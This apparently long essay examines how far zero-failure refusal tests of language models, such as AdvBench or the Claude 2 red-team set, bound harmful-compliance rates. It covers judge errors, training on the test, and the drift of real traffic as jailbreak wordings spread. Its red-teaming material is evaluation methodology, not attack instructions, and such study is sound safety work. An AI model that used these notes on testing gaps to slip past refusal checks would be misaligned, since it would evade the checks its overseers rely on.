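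Broadwater also reports that the estimated failure probability rises with the number of samples before it levels off, and concludes that shallow tests systematically underestimate risk. But the expected share of failures is the same in three samples as in 100, so a shallow test gives a noisy estimate of the average rate, but not one that is too low on average. The share of prompts that have failed at least once does rise with depth. The study also counts incoherent answers as failures, so its rates don't measure refusal failure alone. The average failure rate in the shallow test was 14.4 percent, and one model failed 31.9 percent of the time, far above the rates that a clean test of 520 prompts is meant to rule out.

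### Unclear units in the Claude 2 model card

The result in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 is hard to interpret because the unit being counted is unclear. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts. Gizmodo reported that these included common jailbreaks (wordings that users share online to get past a model's refusals) and that the model gave a harmful response in four cases.

Kaur went back to the card and found two possible denominators, 328 prompts and 1,640 responses, because Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. The count of four refers to prompts for which Anthropic judged the model's output more harmful than a fixed example of a refusal. If prompts are the unit, the failure rate is 1.2 percent, with a two-sided 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But users receive individual responses, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 were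 harmful.

The possible number of harmful responses depends on how Anthropic combined the five responses to each prompt. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts account for between four and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24 to 1.22 percent. If a flag required at least three of the five, there could be as few as 12 harmful responses or as many as 668, a rate of 41 percent, because each of the other 324 prompts might have had one or two without being flagged. The high figure is implausible, but the published numbers do not exclude it. The card reports that the model gave way in about half of its responses to one of the flagged prompts, which suggests that the failures were unevenly spread.

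The choice of unit matters even more when testers adapt. If an expert sends 100 messages and bases each on the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial. Kaur considers counting the messages separately the most likely way to misuse these formulas in the evaluator's favor. If 20 independent campaigns of 100 messages each all fail, the upper bound on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 13.9 percent. Treating the 2,000 messages as independent would give 0.15 percent, which is not a useful bound because each message depends on earlier replies.

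### Failures that the judge misses

If the judge detects 80 percent of failures, the bound of 0.574 percent on the reported rate implies a bound of 0.574/0.8, or 0.72 percent, on the true rate. False alarms do not weaken this bound, because they can only raise the reported rate.

The 80 percent detection rate is itself an estimate. If the judge caught 40 of 50 known failures, its true detection rate could be as low as 66 percent. To keep the total risk of error at 5 percent, the tester can allow 2.5 percent for the judge's detection rate and 2.5 percent for the model's failure rate. The bound then becomes 0.71 percent divided by 0.66, or about 1.07 percent. Uncertainty about the judge adds more to the bound here than the missed failures do.

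The correction also assumes that the judge catches the tested model's failures at the same rate as it caught the 50 examples. A judge may reliably detect open compliance but miss harmful help given inside a story or after a disclaimer. If it always misses one type of failure, even a large number of clean results cannot put an upper limit on how often that type occurs.

In Larsen's data, two judge models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled the same 35,005 responses as refusal, partial answer or compliance, and they agreed on 89.1 percent. Of the 2,915 responses that Haiku labeled as compliance, Llama labeled 940, nearly a third, as refusals. Neither judge is a gold standard, so these figures do not give a detection rate for either. However, a tester using Llama could record no failures on a set of responses where a tester using Haiku would record some.

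A judge can also give different labels to identical responses. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical text all five times at temperature zero, yet Haiku assigned mixed labels for nine of them. Running the judge several times on each response would reduce this noise but would not correct errors the judge makes consistently.

### Training on the test

All these calculations assume that the prompts had no influence on the model. A developer breaks this assumption by testing a model, training it on the prompts it failed and testing it again on the same set. After enough rounds, the model will pass the test regardless of its failure rate on other prompts. In the extreme case, a program that refused exactly the 520 strings in AdvBench and complied with everything else would have a perfect score. The confidence bound's 5 percent error rate does not apply here, because the program was certain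 to pass.

Choosing among versions causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a 1 percent failure rate, on 520 independent prompts and releases one that passes. A single version has a half percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 10 percent with 20 versions and 42 percent with 100. The Bonferroni correction can account for this if the developer fixes the versions before testing and reports how many there were. For 20 versions, it raises the bound to 1.15 percent, as it did for 20 categories. No such correction is available when training uses the prompts or their near-copies, because nobody can count how many models the training process has searched.

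Public test sets can influence a model's development even if nobody intends to cheat. Their prompts appear in papers and code repositories, which can end up in training data, and developers see their models' scores on these prompts throughout development. Families of related prompts make the problem worse, since training on one prompt may teach the model to refuse the others in its family without changing how it responds to other requests.

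The bound becomes valid again if the tester draws new prompts after the developer has fixed the model. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep private test sets under controlled access. Even a private set becomes less reliable if developers see detailed results and train in response, so the tester needs either a fresh sample for each certificate or a limit on how much each test reveals. Anthropic used held-out prompts for the Claude 2 test, so its count of four is more reliable than a perfect score on a public set would be.

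## From the tested prompts to the requests people send

The bound of 0.57 percent applies only to the test distribution, even if the 520 prompts are independent, the judge catches every failure and the developer never trained on the prompts. It does not limit the average failure rate in use unless some assumption links the test distribution to the distribution of real requests. Most real requests are harmless and cannot lead to a refusal failure, so the relevant rate is the average over harmful requests.

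Kaur proves the point with a short counterexample. Let A be a set of prompts that the test distribution almost never produces but that make up nearly all real use. A model that fails on every prompt in A and no others has a failure rate near zero in testing and near 100 percent in use.

The gap can also be large in less extreme cases. Suppose a program that writes test prompts turns one request in 1,000 into a scene from a novel, while users do this with one request in five. If the model fails on 30 percent of such requests and on no others, its failure rate is 0.03 percent under the test distribution and 6 percent in use. The model would pass a test of 520 prompts 86 percent of the time. The 0.57 percent bound would be correct for the test distribution but less than a tenth of the rate in use.

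### Two assumptions that link the test to use

Write Q(x) for the probability of prompt x under the test distribution and P(x) for its probability in use. A tester might assume that no prompt is more than 20 times as common in use as in the test, so that P(x) ≤ 20 × Q(x) for every x. Then

average failure rate in use = Σ P(x)p(x) ≤ 20 × Σ Q(x)p(x) ≤ 20 × 0.574% ≈ 11.5%.

The model would reach this limit if it always failed on a group of prompts that made up 0.574 percent of the test distribution and 11.5 percent of real use.

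Alternatively, the tester might assume that 10 percent of real requests take forms the test never samples, such as another language, and that the other 90 percent follow the test distribution. Since the model could fail on every request in an untested form, the bound is

10% × 1 + 90% × 0.574% ≈ 10.5%.

The two results are similar for 520 prompts, but they respond very differently to more testing.

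| Independent trials, no failures | Bound under the test distribution | Bound in use, if no prompt is over 20 times as common | Bound in use, if 10% of requests take untested forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.574% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| 10,400 | 0.029% | 0.58% | 10.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.06% | 10.003% |

If the tester knows a limit on how much more common a prompt can be in use than in the test, a larger test can make up for the mismatch. A larger test doesn't help with untested forms, because more prompts of the tested forms provide no information about them. To keep the bound in use below 1 percent after 520 refusals, the tester would need to know that no prompt is more than 1.7 times as common in use as in the test, or that untested forms make up less than 0.43 percent of harmful requests.

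### How a tester could check them

Nobody can check the factor of 20 prompt by prompt, because most wordings appear once or not at all in any log of real traffic. A tester can compare frequencies for broad groups, such as categories of harm or languages, but those comparisons don't show how common particular wordings are within each group.

To estimate the share of untested forms, the tester needs a random sample of real harmful requests and a rule for deciding which of them the test could have produced. Suppose the tester examines 300 requests and finds none in an untested form. With a 2.5 percent risk of error for each estimate, the untested share is at most 1.22 percent and the failure rate under the test distribution is at most 0.71 percent. Adding the two limits gives a failure rate in use of at most about 1.9 percent, provided requests in tested forms follow the test distribution.

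However, a tester who has 300 real requests could send them to the model. If the model refuses them all, the upper bound on the failure rate over the traffic they came from is 1.0 percent. This bound is tighter than the 1.9 percent bound, requires fewer prompts, and does not depend on anyone's judgment about which forms the test covers. The requests are therefore more useful as test prompts than as a check on the linking assumption.

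### The operational profile

Software engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, use the term operational profile for the inputs a program receives in use and their relative frequencies. They advise choosing test cases in proportion to those frequencies. For acceptance tests, the customer and the supplier should first agree on a profile and then draw the tests from it at random. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) calls the operational profile perhaps the most impactful and practical method Musa introduced.

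Frequencies matter because many faults almost never cause failures. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

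A language model's results can also depend heavily on the operational profile. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier statistical methods for evaluations, including Miller's, implicitly assume that the test data represent this profile. Zhao reports that in their own evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. Its expected score would be about 87 percent if nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, and about 59 percent if those proportions were reversed. The evaluation used illustrative mixes because nobody had measured real use.

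Zhao separates debug testing, which looks for failures so developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in use. Debug testing favors difficult and suspicious inputs, so public benchmarks of difficult prompts are closer to it than to acceptance testing.

A bound on the failure rate in testing is a cautious bound for real use if failures are at least as common in testing as in real use. Musa and Ackerman describe a project that met this condition because the testers had left out repetitive cases that were unlikely to reveal new failures. The expected failure rate in operation was therefore half the rate in testing. A refusal tester who wants to make the same argument has to show that failures are at least as common among the test prompts as among real requests. A benchmark's reputation for difficulty doesn't show this, because prompts that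 were hard for earlier models may be easy for a new one whose developer trained it on similar prompts, and ordinary users may phrase their requests in ways the benchmark leaves out.

### When only the mix of categories changes

The international safety standard IEC 61508 gives a formula for tests with no failures. The formula assumes that test inputs follow the same distribution as inputs in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how much the upper bound on failure probability can grow when this assumption fails. In the systems they study, such as nuclear reactor protection, a demand is an event that should trigger a shutdown. They divide demands into classes and assume that each class has a fixed failure probability, so only the mix of classes can change. The bound is then multiplied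 by at most the largest ratio between a class's frequency in use and its frequency in the test. The factor of 20 in the refusal example works the same way, with single prompts in place of classes.

In their numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. If the test mix matches real demands, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. If the rarest class grows from 0.2 to 10.2 percent of real demands, a 51-fold increase, the ratio rule gives a bound of 5.1 percent and an exact calculation gives 4.0 percent. The bound rises because six passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 percent in that class.

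A tester who knows which class is uncertain can lower the bound with few extra tests. Another 300 in the rarest class reduce it to 0.22 percent. With 300 more tests in every class, the original 0.1 percent bound would hold as long as no class became more than 10 percentage points more common.

The same reasoning applies to the 520 refusals. If the test has 26 prompts in each of 20 categories, but 60 percent of real harmful requests fall into one category, the bound rises from 0.57 to 6.5 percent. If the tester doesn't know which category that will be, 312 prompts in each category, or 6,240 in total, would keep the bound at about 0.58 percent. Uncertainty about the mix of categories is therefore manageable with a larger test.

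The method depends on each class having the same failure rate in the test as in use. That is more plausible for a reactor, where a class is a particular type of plant event, than for a language model, where people can express the same request in many ways.

### Benchmarks and paraphrase generators as distributions

Zhao handles this variation by describing use at two levels. Let P(d) be the share of real requests that ask for a particular thing d, and let K(x|d) be the share of those requests that use the wording x. The average failure rate in use is then

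Σ P(d) × [Σ K(x|d) p(x)],

where the inner sum runs over the wordings of one request and the outer sum over all requests. Testing the right mix of categories brings the outer frequencies closer to real use but does nothing for the frequencies of wordings. Zhao suggests learning those from the edits users make to their own requests and from the different expressions that occur naturally. If the frequencies remain uncertain, a tester can calculate the worst result over a set of plausible ones.

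A hand-written benchmark provides neither set of frequencies. Its writers made up a list of prompts, probably tried to make it varied, and gave every prompt the same weight. They did not sample the prompts from a larger set. To treat the list as a random sample, a tester has to imagine the other prompts the writers could have produced. The bound then applies to those imagined prompts, which may be quite unlike the requests that users send.

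A paraphrase generator is a distribution in a stricter sense, because a tester can draw from it repeatedly, but its settings determine the probabilities. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) started with 2,000 seed prompts and generated five variants of each. They kept a variant only if a sentence-comparison model scored its similarity to the seed at 0.60 or more, its character overlap with the seed was no higher than 0.90, and its estimated risk was within a set range. Each seed has about the same weight in the result, however often people make that request, and a wording that misses any of the cutoffs cannot appear. These choices suit the study's purpose, which was to examine inconsistent refusals, but they do not reproduce the frequencies in real use.

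With such a generator, the tester can get a valid bound on failures over the generator's output, as long as the calculation accounts for correlation within paraphrase families. To apply the bound to users, the tester must also assume that users phrase requests as the generator does.

### Do models treat equivalent wordings alike?

If a model treated every wording of a request alike, testing one wording of each request would be enough. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) define a property of this kind in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. A model has strong structural safety generalization if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to every input with the same meaning. This would be a very useful linking assumption for a tester, who would not need to know how often each wording occurs.

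Broomfield and colleagues found that changing the form of a harmful request while keeping its meaning changed how safe the models' responses were. They wrote more than 4,000 harmful instructions based on AdvBench and put each into six forms, which varied in language or encoding and in whether the request arrived in one message or several. Another 500 instructions appeared in 13 forms, some as images of text. The models included GPT-4o and members of the Claude 3 and Llama 3 families. Broomfield and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who found that changing a request's tense could affect the safety of the response.

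These results disprove the general assumption for that generation of models, but they do not give a failure rate for current ones. The comparison between forms is also less exact because the judge gave a score of zero both when the model refused and when it failed to understand the request. Some forms may therefore have looked safe because the model could not read them. A more capable successor might understand those forms, in which case the older model's scores of zero would not reliably predict the new model's responses.

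Developers can make the assumption more plausible by changing the system. Broomfield and colleagues had a model rewrite each input as a plain English instruction before answering, and report that this significantly increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. With such a step, a test of plain English requests is more informative about requests in other forms. How informative it is still depends on the rewriting step, which might drop or misread the harmful part of an unusual request.

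Anonto and colleagues tested smaller changes, using ordinary paraphrases. All their prompts were harmless, so the study measured inconsistent refusals of acceptable requests, not harmful compliance. For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it accepted. They then scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and its accepted neighbors, based on its representation of each word, the probability it assigned to the next word and how improbable the whole text was under the model. The confusion rate is the share of refusals with a score of at least 0.75.

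Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7 percent of the prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.88 and 0.40 percent. The difference is partly an effect of the cutoff. The average score was 0.737 for Mistral, just below the cutoff of 0.75, and 0.670 for Qwen, so many more of Mistral's refusals scored above the cutoff. The confusion rate also does not count how often a model answered one paraphrase and refused another from the same family, which would be a more direct measure of inconsistency. The comparison does support the weaker claim that models with the same refusal rate can differ in how their refusals relate to nearby prompts they accept.

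The study also suggests that refusals are more consistent when the wording is risky, which would be reassuring if it applied to harmful requests. For Mistral 7B, the confusion rate was 27.8 percent in a group of risky-looking paraphrases and about 60 percent in some groups of safer-looking ones. But the rate was 27.3 percent in a low-risk group whose paraphrases shared as few words with their seeds as those in the risky group. The group sizes and refusal rates imply that the two lower rates come from five of 18 refusals and three of 11, far too few to show an effect of risk.

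Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues on tasks unrelated to refusal, in which changing a prompt's formatting but not its meaning changed LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Zhao points out that this range does not show how often users encounter the bad formats. For refusals, too, a tester needs to know both how likely each form of a request is to cause a failure and how often users send it.

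### Two benchmarks and 9,089 real queries

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity compared the words in each pair of prompts and gave more weight to rare words. The other used a neural network that places sentences with similar meanings close together. On both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, with average similarities of about 0.18 to 0.19 compared with 0.055 to 0.057.

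When whole distributions were compared, the two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so combining them would be unlikely to reproduce real use. Kaur concludes that a linking assumption is not a harmless formality.

Kaur states explicitly that this comparison provides little information about the requests that matter most. LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary conversations, which are only part of what a deployed model receives. A set of harmful requests would differ from ordinary conversations even if it matched real harmful requests perfectly. As far as Kaur knows, no large public collection of real attack traffic exists, and building one should take priority over enlarging current benchmarks.

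Similarity scores also cannot give the factor of 20 or the share of untested forms. An average similarity of 0.055 does not show how much more common any group of prompts is in use than in the benchmarks, or whether the model fails on prompts the benchmarks lack. A model can refuse two sets of requests alike even when they share few words, and a small change in wording can greatly affect whether it refuses.

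### Testing on past traffic

A developer whose model is already in use can avoid much of this guesswork by testing it on requests people have sent. *Monitoring Informed Testing for IoT* (2018), a paper on software for connected devices, notes that testers can build an operational profile automatically from event logs. Large AI companies have the necessary records. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that OpenAI's published data on how groups of people use ChatGPT is close to the idea of an operational profile.

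If a tester draws 520 harmful requests at random from last month's traffic and the model refuses them all, the 0.57 percent bound applies to last month's harmful requests. Common categories and wordings appear in the sample in roughly their real proportions, and the tester doesn't have to guess a ratio. This result is much better evidence about everyday misuse than a perfect score on a public benchmark.

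The tester first has to find the harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a person would have to read about 520,000 to find 520, so a developer would probably use an automatic filter. If the filter finds only 90 percent of harmful requests, the other 10 percent are missing from the test, and the bound is again about 10.5 percent. The missing requests may also be the riskiest, because an unusual wording that gets past the filter may get past the model's refusal training too.

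New products have no traffic to sample. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) considers it difficult, if not impossible, to know the exact operational profile before release, although similar software can give a rough estimate. For a new language model, the obvious substitute is its predecessor's traffic, but if the new model can do more, people will ask it for things few bothered to request from the old one. Zhao notes that the records also have gaps, because important kinds of request may be rare and privacy limits what developers can study.

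The requests people send also change after release. Suppose each month another 1 percent of harmful requests takes a form absent from the original sample. After six months, the bound on the failure rate in use has risen from 0.57 to 6.5 percent, even though the model is the same. To keep it below 2 percent, the tester would need a fresh sample about every six weeks. Zhao recommends stating how long each claim is valid and which changes call for a new assessment, with light monitoring between full tests. This is a reasonable way to handle gradual change, as long as someone measures how quickly use is changing.

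Users who adapt to the model cause a harder problem. A person who meets a refusal can reword the request, and a wording that works can spread to other people. Reactor protection systems do not face this problem, because accidents do not become more common when the system handles them badly. Suppose a language model always fails on a wording that accounts for one in 100,000 past harmful requests. A sample of 520 has only about a 0.5 percent chance of including it. If the wording spreads until it accounts for one request in ten, a 10,000-fold increase, the failure rate in use is at least 10 percent. The extra tests that Bishop and Povyakalo propose would have helped only if the tester had known in advance which class of prompts would become more common.

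Past traffic contains some of this adaptation because it includes messages from people who tried again after a refusal. Regular sampling of a deployed model's traffic will therefore pick up a successful wording once it becomes common. That may be soon enough for abusive messages, but not for a harm so serious that one failure is too many. Traffic from an older model is even less useful for testing a new one, because its users were searching for the older model's gaps. The developer may have closed those gaps in the new model, and nobody has yet had a chance to look for the new model's gaps.

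Zhao uses the operational profile only for reliability and leaves deliberate attacks to separate security arguments. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make the same distinction, because a security analysis has to consider what a malicious person would do.

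## Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

The size of a test limits what it can show, even if the prompts are independent, the judge makes no errors and the sample matches the requests people send. A test of 520 prompts with no failures supports a bound of about one failure in 174, and a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion refusals with no failures. Engineers who assess aircraft and nuclear software have debated this limit since the early 1990s, because some of their systems have to meet failure rates far below what they could practically demonstrate.

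### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to demonstrate the reliability required of life-critical software. The usual requirement was a failure probability of 10^-7 to 10^-9 for a mission of one to ten hours.

Take the strictest case, a probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour flight. If the failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure is

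10 / −ln(1 − 10^-9) ≈ 10^10 hours.

A tester can shorten the wait by running several copies at once.

| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems. A single failure gives a poor estimate of the failure rate. To distinguish a system that meets the requirement from one ten times worse with reasonable confidence, their method requires three failures, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies. A test with no failures would take about as long, because the rule of three also requires about 3 × 10^10 hours in total.

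### Extrapolating from a record of repairs

Developers normally test a program, repair the fault behind each failure and test again. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the falling failure rates and extends it to predict the rate after the latest repair. If the curve were trustworthy, the tester could claim a very low failure rate without observing it.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data in an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, the flight requirement allows a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. The extended line reaches that level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only once in about 10^14 inputs, so finding it would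 take about 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the straight-line trend continues to failure probabilities a hundred billion times lower than any in the data.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, shows the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 6,380 seconds of testing and repair, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds, so nearly 12 times as much testing and repair time raised the estimate less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

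Littlewood considers it a more serious problem for safety-critical software that the latest repair may have introduced a new fault. The earlier test record gives no upper bound on the damage such a fault could do. His cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free testing since the repair.

Developers who retrain a model whenever users find a way past its refusals go through a similar cycle. The first reports tend to concern wordings that many people try, and later ones rarer wordings. Retraining can also change how the model responds to requests unrelated to the report, so Littlewood's rule seems even more appropriate here than for ordinary software. If a model fails on two of 520 prompts and, after retraining, refuses 520 new ones, the bound of 0.57 percent comes entirely from the second test.

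### Several programs that fail together

Another way to reach very low failure rates is to combine several moderately reliable programs. Three teams write separate versions, and the system uses the answer that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails on one execution in a million and the failures are independent, the probability that two or more fail on the same execution is about 3 × 10^-12. At one execution a second, the system's failure probability over an hour is then about 10^-8. If the failures are not independent, that hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10^-2, according to Butler and Finelli.

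Testing cannot establish independence at these levels. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence implies a joint failure rate of about 3 × 10^-10 per hour. If the true joint rate is 10^-7, a test lasting 100 years has about a 92 percent chance of finding no joint failure. The tester would probably take this result as support for independence, even though the system fails over 300 times as often as independence predicts.

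The assumption that versions of a program fail independently has held up poorly at failure rates high enough to observe. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who collected 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, and they failed together so much more often than independence predicted that the experimenters rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Littlewood gives two reasons: programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If one version has failed on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

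The same problem arises when a developer adds a filter to a language model. Suppose tests show that the model fails on at most one harmful request in 1,000 and that the filter misses at most one in 1,000. Multiplying these rates to get one in a million assumes that the two fail independently, but a request in an unfamiliar code may be hard for both. If the filter misses exactly the requests on which the model fails, the combined rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Showing a combined rate of one in a million takes about three million trials of the two together without a failure. The filter may well be worth having, since the software experiments also found that redundancy improves reliability, but the size of the improvement is hard to measure.

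### Even odds after a clean run

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a system has run for some time without a failure, and the assessor knows little else about it, the chance that it will run equally long again without a failure is only about one half.

The derivation is short. Suppose a system with a constant failure rate λ has run for t hours without failing. The chance of this is e^(−λt). An assessor with little prior knowledge might treat every value of λ as equally plausible, in which case Bayes' theorem gives λ the probability density t × e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another s hours is e^(−λs), and averaging it over this density gives

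∫ e^(−λs) × t e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s).

When the past and future runs are equally long (s = t), the chance of no failures in the future run is one half. For that chance to reach 95 percent, the past run must be 19 times as long as the future one.

For refusals, the uniform prior gives almost the same formula. If a model has refused n prompts in a row, the chance that it also refuses the next m is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 520 refusals, the chance is 50 percent for another 520 in a row, 9 percent for another 5,000 and 0.05 percent for another million.

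These percentages depend on the prior. With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the chance of another 520 refusals is 71 percent instead of 50, and the chance of another million is about 2 percent. Under either prior, 520 clean trials give little reason to expect a clean record over much longer use.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but once a tester can run millions of cases, the main question becomes whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging what counts as a failure are completely trustworthy. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B.

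Littlewood and Strigini corrected two misreadings of their argument. They had set no fixed limit on the failure probability that evidence can support, although other writers had credited them with one, often 10^-4 or 10^-5. They thought it absurd to apply one limit to every system, because what can be shown depends on the system and the available evidence. Some people had also used their argument to defend existing certification practice, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9, regulators may as well approve software because its developers followed good practice. Littlewood and Strigini replied that good practice does not guarantee extreme reliability, and that assessors should say so when the evidence is weak. An AI developer could similarly argue that because very low failure rates are impossible to measure, a thorough safety process should count as proof of them.

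### How much prior evidence can add

Assessors usually know more about a system than its test results. They may have reviewed its design, analyzed its code or used earlier versions. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference, a method for combining such knowledge with testing. The expert states a single belief, such as "I am 99 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.05 percent," instead of a full prior distribution. The method then finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief.

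Write y for the claimed limit and x for the remaining doubt, here 0.05 percent and 1 percent. Before any testing, the worst case puts all of the expert's confidence exactly at y and all of the doubt on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

x + y − xy ≈ 1.05%.

Almost all of this figure comes from the 1 percent of doubt. Fifty demands without a failure rule out a system that always fails. The worst case now assigns that doubt to a failure rate of about 2 percent, which is high enough to matter but low enough that a system would fairly often pass all 50 demands. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls to 0.0573 percent, only slightly above the original claim.

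Under this method, if a developer starts out 99 percent confident that the average failure rate is at most one in 10,000, the 520 refusals lower the worst-case chance that the next harmful request succeeds from 1.01 percent to 0.011 percent. If the developer starts out only 50 percent confident, the worst-case chance after the test is 0.063 percent. With the uniform prior, the chance after the test is 0.19 percent. These figures are averages over the developer's remaining uncertainty, so they are not comparable with the 0.57 percent confidence bound.

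Most of the gain comes from the developer's initial belief. The test makes high failure rates implausible, but it hardly distinguishes a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 2,000, since a model with the higher rate would still pass 77 percent of the time. Someone who doubts the developer's grounds for 99 percent confidence has no reason to accept the result.

The method also cannot bring the worst-case figure below the expert's original claim of one in 10,000, no matter how many failure-free trials follow, because nothing in the stated belief supports a lower rate.

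Correlated tests cause further problems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extended the method to tests that may not be independent. Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, favorable results will eventually reduce that confidence. In some scenarios, a run without failures gives less confidence than a run with some failures. One possible explanation is that if outcomes tend to come in streaks, a long run without failures may be only a streak, whereas an occasional failure suggests that the tests covered more varied conditions.

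Researchers have also applied the approach to machine learning and to software updates. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses it to combine evidence from a neural network's development with records of its operation, and identifies changes in the operational profile as a major challenge. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a version for when evidence suggests that a new system improves on the one it replaces. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive worst-case probabilities that software will keep operating without failure. These are closer to what someone deploying a model wants to know than the chance of failure on the next request.

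### Arguing that some failures cannot happen

The floor disappears if the expert gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults. Each clean trial then raises that probability, and after enough of them the expert can be nearly certain that the system has none. Bishop and colleagues think an expert might find this belief easier to defend than one in a tiny but nonzero failure rate. If a system is very simple and engineers have verified parts of it mathematically, they may have got it completely right.

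This argument is weak for a language model's refusals. The model gives every possible next word-fragment a positive probability, so unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely fragments, any harmful text has some chance of appearing, though it may be negligible. Nobody has proposed that a large model is simple enough to be free of faults. There is also no formal specification of harmful help to verify a model against. Littlewood notes that, in general, a proof guarantees little if the specification fails to capture what people need.

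The argument works better for a simple component outside the model. Littlewood describes a safety system in which a simple backup supports a complex primary program. If the primary fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1 percent chance that the backup has any fault, the combined failure probability is at most

10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6.

The calculation assumes that whether the primary fails is independent of whether the backup is faulty, which is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently. The calculation is also conservative, because it treats a faulty backup as failing whenever the primary does.

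In an AI service, such a component might be an access rule that keeps the model from opening a restricted database without authorization. Engineers can analyze the rule without testing every wording of a request. But it protects only against harm that depends on the database, not against the model revealing dangerous information it learned in training.

According to Bishop and colleagues, the main protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear plant was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this claim. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the system on that basis, and later testing supported the revised figure. Supporting that figure at 99 percent confidence takes about 4,600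 demands without a failure, compared with 46,000 for the original. A developer whose refusal tests support only a modest claim could similarly strengthen other safeguards and rely less on refusal.

### When large tests are practical

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that estimating software reliability helps engineers manage risk and is practical in some cases but not all. He notes that showing a failure probability of at most one in a million with 99 percent confidence requires 4.61 million tests without a failure. His group's test system ran 320 cases per second on one processor core, so the whole test would take about four hours.

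He also explains why a rough estimate is useful. Suppose a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and the mechanical part fails once in 100 demands. A third component, which has no backup, fails once in 100,000. If engineers assume that the program practically never fails, they will concentrate on the third component. But if the program also fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, the pair fails together once in 10,000, ten times as often as the third component. With an estimate accurate only to the nearest factor of ten, the engineers would know to concentrate on the pair instead.

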